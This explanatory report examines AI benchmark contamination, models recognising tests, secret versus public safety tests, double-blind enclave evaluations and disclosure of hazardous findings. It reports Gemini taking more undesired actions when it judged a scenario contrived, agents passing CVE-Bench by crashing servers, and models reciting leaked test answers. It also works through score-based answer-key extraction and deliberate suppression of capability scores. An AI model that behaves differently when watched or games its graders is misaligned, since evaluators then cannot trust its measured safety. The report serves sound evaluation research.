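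Training to the test isn't necessarily cheating, since a model that improves on similar tasks has learned something, but the value of that improvement depends on how far it carries over to other work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared results on 89 software tasks with results on versions that had different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have caused some of the drop by making the tasks harder. Giving both versions to skilled programmers would help show whether they did.

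Sometimes it's hard to tell training to the test from a leak. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. A hidden check requires each of the four voices to stay within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention this requirement. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges. The model might have guessed them, because harmony textbooks give standard vocal ranges. But it listed hidden rules for 34 of 66 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so for only six. General textbook knowledge doesn't easily explain that increase. An AI judge did the counting, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

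A public test also loses value when developers use it to choose between models. As with the private versions on Chatbot Arena, the highest scorer probably owes some of its lead to luck or to the quirks of that test, even if the developer reports every score honestly. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, gave new questions to some lesser-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard, and many did substantially worse. They concluded that these models' makers were mainly gaming the test. Selection by score could produce the same pattern without gaming, because models whose scores overstate their ability tend to end up at the top of a ranking.

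### Models that recognise a test

A model trained on text about a famous test scenario may recognise it and behave differently. This is a particular problem for tests of behaviour, which are supposed to show how the model acts in ordinary use.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 openly available models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and 24 did better than chance. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people in earlier research. When a second experiment separated a prompt's purpose from its format, the best figure fell to 62%. Some models that had done well fell to chance, apparently because they had been recognising the layout of a typical benchmark question.

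The researchers then presented 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a published refusal test, in different ways. On average, 35 models complied with 18% of the requests in their original form, 13% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12% when it described the situation as real. Nayan and colleagues warn that models may behave more safely in tests than in use. These averages give that warning little support, because the models complied no more often when the prompt described the situation as real. The models were also fairly small, and the experiment varied hints about testing but did not measure whether the models had memorized HarmBench.

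Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Google's Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions after reasoning that a scenario was contrived. It often treated the scenario as a hacking puzzle or a simulation without consequences. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 also frequently mistakes real use for a test. An evaluator who reuses a famous scenario therefore can't assume that a model will look better if it recognises the scenario. Researchers could isolate the effect of publication by running the famous scenario and a newly written equivalent on the same model.

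### Why leaks matter more for safety tests

When an ordinary benchmark leaks, a buyer may pay too much for a mediocre model. A leaked safety test can make a model seem safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the test measures.

A leaked refusal test makes a model look safer. The formula is easier to read here in terms of failures:

observed failure rate = (1 − c)(1 − p).

If a model has learned to refuse the half of a test's prompts that leaked, but still answers 20% of other dangerous requests, its measured failure rate will be only 10%. Developers are supposed to train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model can learn the published wordings without learning the danger behind them. It then refuses a familiar request for a poison recipe and answers a new one. Nobody seems to have measured this directly on a real refusal test.

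A leaked capability test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. For example, OpenAI's threshold on TroubleshootingBench, its laboratory test, is 36.4%. A model with a true score of 25% would cross it if the model had memorised leaked answers to one question in six. This example is hypothetical, since OpenAI keeps the questions private. The developer might then restrict a model that can't help a novice in a laboratory. Leaks exaggerate the danger less in tests of hazardous facts, because a model that has memorised a hazardous answer can give it to someone.

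A developer that knows the items could also train the model to fail them, or block the answers with a filter, while leaving the model's ability intact. If the model gets every known item wrong, its score falls from its true value p to (1 − c)p, where c is the share of items known. With a true score of 0.60 and a quarter of the items known, the developer could get any result from 0.45 to 0.70. There seems to be no documented case of this, but a company that wants to stay under a threshold has a motive. An evaluator could check by testing the same knowledge with new questions, which such narrow suppression wouldn't affect.

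### How well leaks can be detected

The easiest way to keep a published test out of training data is to add a canary string, a unique string of characters that the test's creators put in every file so that developers can find the files and delete them. If a model can later reproduce the string, its developer must have missed some. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, introduced the idea in 2022, but many test creators never adopted it. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists four widely used tests without a canary, including MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

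Canaries only work if developers cooperate. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that they do nothing to stop a developer who wants to train on the test. Even well-meaning developers don't always use them. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that models including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench string, and that Google chooses not to filter by canary. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google searches for the benchmark questions themselves, which also catches copies without a canary, but said they would personally prefer to use both methods. Adding a canary filter would take little effort and could also catch discussions of a test that don't quote its questions.

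A model can reproduce a canary string without having been trained on the test's questions, because the string may also appear in a blog post. A model can also have been trained on leaked questions and not reproduce the string, because anyone who copies a test can leave the string out. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses the same canary in its public files and its private questions. If a developer never had access to the public files but its model reproduces the string, the private questions must have leaked. It would be hard to show that a developer never copied a public website, so a different string for the private questions would work better.

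Researchers can get more convincing evidence by writing a parallel test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the original. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI created in 2024 to match GSM8k. Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems, of which 1,205 remained after checks and matching. To make sure the two sets were equally hard, the researchers asked other people to pick out the new problem from a group with four old ones. They succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes.

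Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on them, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to the text of GSM8k, as they would if they had memorised parts of it. But a drop didn't mean that a model couldn't reason, since Phi-2 lost 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems.

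The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, a small gap doesn't prove that a test hasn't leaked, because a leak can barely raise the score of a model that would get nearly everything right anyway, as the formula also predicts.

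Parallel tests need many questions to reveal a leak. With about 1,200 questions in each set and scores around 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of about three points between the two sets. With 156 questions in each, the size of TroubleshootingBench, and scores around 50%, chance can produce a gap of 11 points. More than a fifth of such a test would have to leak before the gap stood out. Many expert-written safety tests are this small, and finding experts to write a second set is expensive.

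An easier way to check whether a model saw test questions during training is to compare its performance on questions published before and after its training data ends. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes a 2023 study in which GPT-4 easily solved problems from programming contests held before September 2021 but struggled with later ones. Harder recent contests could produce the same result, so a sudden drop at the cutoff is more convincing than a gradual decline. The method also needs a steady supply of new questions, because each new model has a later cutoff.

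Statistical detectors look for signs that a model has seen a text before, such as the model predicting its wording unusually well. They perform poorly when the seen and unseen texts are otherwise alike. *Excess Separability* cites a detector that read a model's internal activity. For texts that had appeared once or twice in training, it scored 54 and 52 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The paper recommends that test creators set aside a random share of their items at the start, so that researchers can later use them as a matched comparison set.

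Published scores rarely come with the results of a contamination check. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination. They had two outside readers examine 41 documents, including developers' releases and research papers, and none of the documents addressed all five kinds. The finding is rough because the readers often disagreed about which kinds applied to a document.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

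An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found leaked answers and faulty marking in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. The test has 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a problem and has to fix the code, and hidden checks determine whether the fix works. OpenAI, which tracks progress in coding as part of its safety framework, helped create this version of the test in 2024.

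OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly because the checks required details that the task description didn't mention. The review covered only hard cases, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole test, but at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were faulty. OpenAI considered those tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass. A model without inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

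GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required adding a setting with a particular name, which the task description didn't mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had a setting with that name. It could have learned this from the software's release notes without seeing the test.

To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over as many as 15 turns per task. All three could recite parts of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number. The published examples prove that the test had leaked, but they don't show what share of tasks was affected, so nobody can use the formula to correct the scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other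 developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

### A model of strategic evaluation

Even without a leak, a developer that wants a high score has reason to concentrate on what a public test covers. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, uses game theory to work out whether an evaluator could get better results by keeping its choice of tasks secret.

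In this game, many tasks matter to society, some more than others. The evaluator knows only some of them, and the developer may know others. The evaluator first announces how it will pick and score tasks. The developer then chooses a model solely to maximize its expected score, and the evaluator runs the test.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best outcome for society when the evaluator doesn't know every task, because the list might omit an important one. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every public test does harm.

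Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list secret and draws one task from it at random. The developer does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up. Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

4B × TV(μ, π).

Here μ is how much each task matters to society, π is how likely the developer thinks each task is to appear, and TV measures how far apart the two are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on the same task. If π matches μ, the loss is zero.

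In an example with invented numbers, a developer divides its safety work between English and Swahili, which matter equally. Its score in each language is the square root of the share of effort it spends there. If the evaluator publishes an English-only test, the developer puts all its effort into English and averages 0.50 across the two languages. If the test is secret and the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that it is in English, it puts 69% of its effort into English and averages 0.69. An even split would give the best possible average, 0.71.

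The improvement only requires the developer to think the evaluator might have Swahili questions, even if the evaluator has none. Secrecy helps here because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. Once the developer learns the truth, it goes back to English.

Repeated testing reveals more of the test. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each round and there are N tasks in total, the upper limit on society's loss after t rounds is 4B × kt/(kt + N). With 400 tasks and ten revealed each round, the limit reaches a fifth of 4B after ten rounds and half of 4B after 40. Using fewer tasks per round slows this increase but makes each score less reliable, because its variance is roughly proportional to 1/k.

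The evaluator can recover by finding out what its test misses, for instance from users' complaints, and adding tasks that cover it. New questions of the same kind as before would not be enough, since the developer would still know what to prepare for. Truong and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. In the simulation, results are worst when the evaluator reveals many tasks and rarely updates the test, which they say many benchmarks do by default. The simulation uses the same assumptions as the theory, so it can't show whether real developers behave this way.

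The assumption about beliefs is the weakest, because nobody can easily measure what a developer expects to be tested on, and a developer that guesses badly will prepare for the wrong things. Evaluators may also be too slow to fill the gaps. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of tests, added only about 20 in five years. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this theory, secrecy made scores less useful on a few tests.

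### What publication gives in return

Publishing a test lets other people find its mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public. It at first recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test's public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. An AI-assisted review found faults in 27%, and human engineers found faults in 34%. Scores had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months, and outsiders who had seen only those scores could not have found the faults.

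Criticism of a published test can also lead its creators to fix it. In CVE-Bench, a hacking test, an agent must exploit a particular flaw to produce an effect on a server. CAISI found that some agents instead flooded the server with data until it crashed, and the marking software counted this as a success. At least 4.8% of logs from CAISI's own version of the test contained a false success of this kind. Such errors can make a model look better at hacking than it is. CVE-Bench's creators released an updated version that closes several loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes.

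Open tests also make replication possible. Another group first found that Kimi K3.1 Pro shows knowledge of hidden rules, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment before relying on the result. The first group found hidden rules in 23% of attempts, and the second found them in 14% of tasks that the model was solving normally. These figures aren't directly comparable, but in both experiments hidden rules appeared far more often with the newer model than with its predecessor.

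Other researchers can reuse an open test for purposes its creators never planned. Nayan and colleagues took their harmful requests from HarmBench instead of writing 200 of their own. The altered software tasks that exposed the drop in Kimi's score came from an existing set. Reuse matters most to groups that could not pay experts to write a new test.

Some of these benefits don't require publishing the questions. Esposito and Zhang argue that openness about procedures can make evaluators more accountable without revealing the questions in use. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, promising to release their evaluation code while keeping the questions private at first. Readers can then check the method, but not whether a question is badly worded or its listed answer is wrong.

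A poor result on a published test can still be informative. If a model answers dangerous requests from a refusal test that has been public for years, its safeguards are probably weak, because its developer could have trained on those exact prompts. Similarly, a low score on an old capability test is fairly good evidence that the model lacks the ability, if the evaluator tried hard to elicit it and nobody suppressed the answers.

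## Can a test stay secret and still be trusted?

An evaluator can stop developers from training on a test by keeping its questions secret, but outsiders then have to trust that the questions are good. The questions are also hard to hide from the developer, whose computers usually run the model and so receive every one. Evaluators have several ways to reduce the trust that a secret test requires. The most ambitious method hides the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. In August 2026, Google and its partners announced the first trial of this method on a commercial model.

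### What outsiders lose

When a test is secret, outsiders can't check it for errors or bias, rerun it, or study the items a model failed. They depend on the owner for all of this, who may have other interests. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of Scale AI, which ranks models with private questions and also sells training data to developers. Even if nobody at Scale copies a question, that data might resemble the test, which would favour Scale's clients.

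One proposal is to keep a test's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answers, the rule for marking a response and the formula that turns marks into a score. The design is an explanation of what the test is meant to measure, with evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, works roughly this way. Its owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The measurement agency NIST does something similar for face recognition software. It keeps its test images private and publishes its protocols and results, including evidence of demographic bias.

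Truong and colleagues count the scoring formula as part of a test's content because of Chatbot Arena, the site that ranks models by visitors' votes. Its prompts change constantly, but its formula is public and fixed, so companies can work towards a high rating without making their models better in general. Hiding the scoring, however, makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in it, which they often do. CAISI, for example, noticed that a hacking test counted crashed servers as successful attacks.

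### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath covers mathematics rather than safety, but it is an unusually well-documented example of a secret test. When Epoch announced the test in November 2024, it didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for it, because Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to say so. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing its o3 model, which set a record on the test.

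In January 2025 Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was the sponsor.

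In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the benchmark material. Outsiders had no way to check this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI's reported score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on a held-out set of 50 problems. OpenAI would receive that set's questions but not their solutions.

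The problems also contained many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, it put the share with errors at 42% in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected or removed 19 of 50. After the corrections, scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects posts by Epoch and others. The errors therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but they led people to underestimate how much of the test a model could solve.

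Epoch found and disclosed these errors itself, about 19 months after announcing FrontierMath. Errors can last as long in a public test. SWE-bench Verified came out in 2024, and OpenAI published its audit of the test in February 2026. But anyone could have audited SWE-bench Verified sooner, while few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could have audited FrontierMath.

The case also shows a weakness in the advice to publish only the design. Epoch published its prompt, its code and a few sample problems, but none of these would have revealed errors in the hidden problems. To find such errors, an outsider has to see some of the hidden problems. *TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private testing, proposed that an auditor be able to check a secret test's quality. The audit could have been small, because if 42% of problems are faulty, a random sample of ten will include at least one faulty problem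 more than 99% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise the fault, which could take an expert days for a problem at this level.

### How secret items leak

A developer's servers receive the full text of every question an evaluator sends. Truong and colleagues point out that the developer can log these questions, which may then end up in training data by accident or on purpose. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) give this risk as the reason that the organisers of ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles, ran o3 only on their "semi-private" set and kept their fully held-out puzzles away from OpenAI's servers (*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*).

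A test can also leak during marking if the evaluator uses another company's language model, because that company receives both the questions and the answer key. *QuArch* (2025), a test of knowledge about computer design, therefore requires its users to run the marking model on their own machines or use a service that guarantees not to train on what it receives.

Test questions can also leak through transcripts. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used a test whose questions the researchers weren't allowed to publish, so they stored only a coded fingerprint of each one. Before releasing their data, they searched it for fragments of the questions and found 5,669 matches in 198 files, because the model had restated the questions in its reasoning. They released the derived figures openly and put the transcripts under the same access terms as the test.

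A developer can learn a test's answers from scores alone if it can get enough of them. Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and a developer can submit answer sheets and see its exact score. It first answers A to everything, then changes the first answer to B. If the score rises, B is right, and if it falls, A was right. If the score stays the same, trying C shows whether the answer is C or D. Repeating this for each question reveals the whole answer key in at most 201 submissions. A developer gets a weaker version of the same advantage by testing many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. An evaluator can slow this down by limiting submissions and rounding the scores.

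### A public set and a held-out set

The most common compromise is to divide the items at random, publish one group, hold out the other and test each model on both. Outsiders can inspect the public items to judge the quality of the whole test. If a model does much better on the public items, its training data probably included them or something close to them, and the held-out score is the better estimate of its ability. Readers still have to trust the evaluator to divide the items at random, keep the held-out ones secret and report both scores.

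Some evaluators publish samples that never belonged to the live test. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, plans to release ten to twenty such grammar items per language. It argues that readers can trust its scores without seeing the live items, because its creators checked its judging panel's marks against those of professional annotators. That check gives little evidence of whether the hidden items are sound. Samples the owner picks may also be better or worse than the live items.

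As with a parallel test, this comparison needs many items to reveal a leak. Suppose each set has 100 items and a model gets about 60% right. If nothing has leaked, the gap between the two scores will stay within

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.136

about 95% of the time. So a gap has to exceed about 14 percentage points to stand out from chance. For a leak to raise the public score by that much, the model would have to have memorised about a third of the public items. Even if the true gap were 14 points, the comparison would reveal it only about half the time.

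Adding public items doesn't help much. With 1,000 public items and 100 held-out ones, the gap still has to exceed 10 points to be detected. To detect a five-point gap, an evaluator needs about 740 items in each set.

FrontierMath shows the same difficulty with real scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the easier tiers, while Epoch withheld the other 53. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. A leak could explain this 10-point gap, but so could chance, because with groups of this size only a gap above about 15 points would stand out.

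In Tier 4 the gap went the other way. OpenAI's model solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had with solutions, and 55% of the 20 that Epoch held out. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were held out.

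These three models come from the same company and probably succeed on many of the same problems, so their results aren't independent. The most likely explanation is still that the held-out problems are easier for AI, or that more of OpenAI's problems had wrong answers before the 2026 revision. Either would make a leak harder to detect, because a model that had memorised some of OpenAI's problems might still do no better on them than on the held-out ones. Epoch could check by comparing scores on the two groups for models from other developers, which haven't had access to either group's solutions. If those models also do better on the held-out problems, the groups weren't equally hard.

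### Renewing the items

A held-out set becomes less reliable as more developers' servers receive it, so Truong and colleagues recommend replacing the items regularly. MLCommons keeps a reserve of AILuminate prompts for this purpose. Once a set is retired, the evaluator can publish it so that outsiders can check old scores and look for errors.

When an evaluator replaces the items in a secret test, readers have to trust that the new ones are as hard as the old ones. If a developer's score then falls from 70% to 62%, its new model may be worse or the test may be harder. The evaluator can check whether the test is harder by running an unchanged, downloadable model on both sets. The items stay secret because the evaluator runs the model on its own computers.

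Replacing test items also costs money, because experts have to write the new ones. Software can generate any number of variations from a template at little cost, but a developer that works out the template can generate its own variations and train a model on them.

### Randomised answers

*CapBencher* proposes a way to publish a test's questions while partly hiding the answers. The test's creators rewrite each question so that it has several correct answers, then publish only one, picked at random, as the solution. For example, they might turn "What is 17 × 3?" into "Work out 17 × 3, then add either 1 or 2." Both 52 and 53 are now correct, and a coin toss decides which one is published as the solution.

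If every question has two equally likely answers, even a perfect model will score at most 50% on average. With 100 questions, it would score 59 or more by luck less than 5% of the time, so a model that does so has probably learned the published answers. This check requires no access to the model's inner workings. *CapBencher* reports that the method detects such models accurately across a range of tests and training methods, and that the altered test still ranks models in the same order.

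A simple ceiling works best on strong models. Let p be the share of questions a model can really solve and c the share whose published answers it has memorised. Its expected score is

c + (1 − c)p/2.

A model that can solve every question and has memorised a quarter of the answers will score about 62%, well above the ceiling. If it can solve only 60% of the questions, the same leak raises its score from 30% to 47.5%. That is a large gain, but the score is still below the ceiling, so the leak would go undetected.

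Outsiders can check the questions and confirm that each published answer is correct. They have to trust the creators to choose the answers at random and keep the choices secret until publication. But because the questions are public, a developer can still train on similar ones. The method also can't be used for questions too hazardous to publish, and it doesn't suit refusal tests, where the evaluator wants one particular kind of response.

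### Fingerprints of sealed items

An evaluator can prove that it hasn't changed a secret test by publishing a fingerprint of it, which programmers call a hash. This is a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. The evaluator would proceed as follows:

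1. It adds some random text to each item, so that nobody can guess a short question and confirm the guess by calculating its fingerprint.
2. It publishes the fingerprints, with a date, before it tests any models.
3. It runs the test and publishes the scores.
4. When it retires the items, it releases them with the random text, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprints and compare.

This stops an owner from quietly dropping the questions that a favoured client got wrong. It doesn't show that the questions are good or that the owner kept them from the client. Until the owner publishes the questions, readers must also trust that it used the sealed ones and marked the answers fairly.

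Fingerprints would make an outside audit of a live test more convincing. The auditor could pick ten fingerprints at random and ask to see those items in confidence. The owner couldn't substitute better items, because their fingerprints wouldn't match the ones the auditor picked.

A developer could do the same with its model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could give evaluators one version and sell another, and they suggest labelling each version with an identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. The identifier could be a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, although customers would still need some assurance that the product they use runs on those weights.

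### When each side has something to hide

None of these methods keeps the questions from the company that runs the model. NIST avoids this problem in its face recognition tests because vendors submit their software to NIST. The developers of the most advanced AI models won't hand over their weights, which are very expensive to produce and could be useful to a rival or a hostile government.

This is another case of the mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. The evaluator may need the model's weights, and the developer needs the test questions because its model can't answer them otherwise. The evaluator may also want to hide its scoring method so that the developer can't tailor a model to it. Bucknall and colleagues find that existing arrangements rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

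Secure computation changes what each side requires. If a sealed computer can run the test, the developer doesn't have to receive the questions and the evaluator doesn't have to receive the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a system that uses secure enclaves. An enclave is a protected environment inside a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. A test goes through these steps:

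1. The developer or the evaluator rents a suitable computer and starts the enclave. Whoever does this can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of all the software in the enclave. Each side compares it with the fingerprint of the software it expects, and uploads nothing unless they match.
3. The developer uploads its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads its questions and any code for marking the answers. Both travel in encrypted form.
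4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out parts that contain trade secrets, but software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. When both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they have agreed should get them.

The chip's signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into it, so both sides must trust the manufacturer to protect those numbers and not to conspire with the company that owns the computer. The software must also have no security flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025) notes that researchers have found several kinds of attack on enclaves, including ones that infer secrets from side effects of a computation. The signed fingerprint helps because users can refuse an enclave that runs a software version with a known weakness.

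### The August 2026 trial

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. Evaluators had previously relied on contracts and on promises not to log their questions, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Trask and colleagues give the details in the technical report.

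The partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in an enclave on Google's cloud. The nonprofit AVERI used prompts from AILuminate's reserve that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and the model's answers, and its staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The software came from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for working with private data.

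The 2026 trial was a real advance on a 2024 rehearsal because it protected confidential assets. In the rehearsal, Anthropic and the UK institute used the system on a small, public model and five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the rehearsal did not protect anyone's "actual confidential assets".

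But the trial fell short of the full design, as Trask and colleagues disclose. Google's model depended on proprietary code that the engineers couldn't replace in time, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or confirm that all of it used approved operations. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because the process uses private keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

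Google was therefore the developer, the owner of the computer and part of the verification. The design protects an evaluator best when those roles belong to different companies. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but AVERI had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" implies. AVERI would depend on Google much less if the next trial ran on another company's cloud and used an outside verification service.

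The report gives no test scores, so it is evidence that the method can work, but not that Gemini is safe. All the organisations behind the report took part in the trial, and half of its 30 authors work at Google.

The trial used a single processor, but the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, and say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. They hope to standardise this work until it takes almost no human effort. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation, and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

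A list of questions is easy to run in an enclave, but a test of an agent that needs the internet is not, because the enclave works by blocking outside connections. The developer would also have to load its safety filters along with the model, or the evaluator would be testing something different from the product. An enclave also doesn't improve the test itself, so it would not have corrected FrontierMath's wrong answers.

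The table compares the remedies, including an outside audit of the items.

| Remedy | What it protects | Whom one must still trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set with a held-out set | The held-out score, from training on the public items | The evaluator, to divide the items at random; the developer, not to keep the held-out ones | Small sets reveal only large leaks |
| Renewed items | Later scores, from earlier leaks | The evaluator, to keep the difficulty constant | Expensive for expert-written tests |
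| Randomised answers | The answer key | The test's creators, to choose at random | Can miss leaks in weaker models; the questions are public |
| Published fingerprints | The test, from later changes by its owner | The owner, to mark fairly and keep the items secret | Says nothing about quality |
| Confidential audit of a random sample | Readers, from a badly made test | The auditor's skill and discretion | Experts need time for each item |
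| Secure enclave | The items, from the developer; the weights, from the evaluator | The chip's manufacturer, the owner of the computer and any code that nobody can inspect | One small trial so far; hard to use with agents |

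## How much should evaluators disclose when findings could help an attacker?

Under most guidance, evaluators should publish what they tested, how the model did and how certain they are, but withhold the prompts, methods and data that someone could reuse in an attack. This is hard to apply because a sceptical reader often needs the same details that would help an attacker. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether an evaluator withheld something because it is dangerous or because it is commercially valuable.

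### Dangerous information and trade secrets

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines information hazards as "information that may be harmful to share". A biology report creates one if it reveals how to get dangerous help from a model, and a cyber report does so if it describes an unpatched flaw. Even a result alone can be hazardous, because an attacker who reads that only one named model can do a dangerous task learns which model to use. But if the evaluator withholds the result, the public can't judge whether the developer's safety claims are true.

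The law also limits what researchers can publish. A study of how AI helps with weapons development might accidentally break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. This is another reason researchers often use harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

Trade secrets differ from information that helps attackers because the harm comes from a rival learning them. An evaluator can tell the two apart by asking whether a passage would still need removing if every competitor already knew it. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards would, but the cost of a training run would not. Some information is sensitive for both reasons. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises keeping private the data that improves a model's biology scores because of misuse, commercial concerns and "attention hazards", the risk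 that a report might give someone the idea of an attack.

This overlap lets a developer give one reason for withholding information when its real reason is the other. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a project that Google supported, counts both leaks of intellectual property and exploitation by state-backed attackers as "security risks". That makes sense for designing safeguards, since the same safeguards protect against both. But when a developer removes a passage for "security", readers can't tell whether publishing it would endanger them or only help a competitor. A developer could also call a dangerous weakness confidential business information to avoid admitting that it exists.

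OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's (2026) published account of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The legal team can judge a breach of confidentiality, but neither team is an obvious choice to judge a biological hazard.

In its published principles, SecureBio treats redactions of hazardous material separately from redactions of confidential business information. It identifies hazardous material by checking a list of topics that models should refuse to discuss, by consulting academics, civil society and governments, or both. Developers can flag confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

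### The Canadian and international guidance

The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote guidance on what evaluators should share, which ISED published. Its default is to maximise transparency. At a minimum, it asks evaluators to report:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to
- what they measured and how
- which model or system they tested, with its settings
- the limitations of the results, including statistical uncertainty
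- any conflicts of interest

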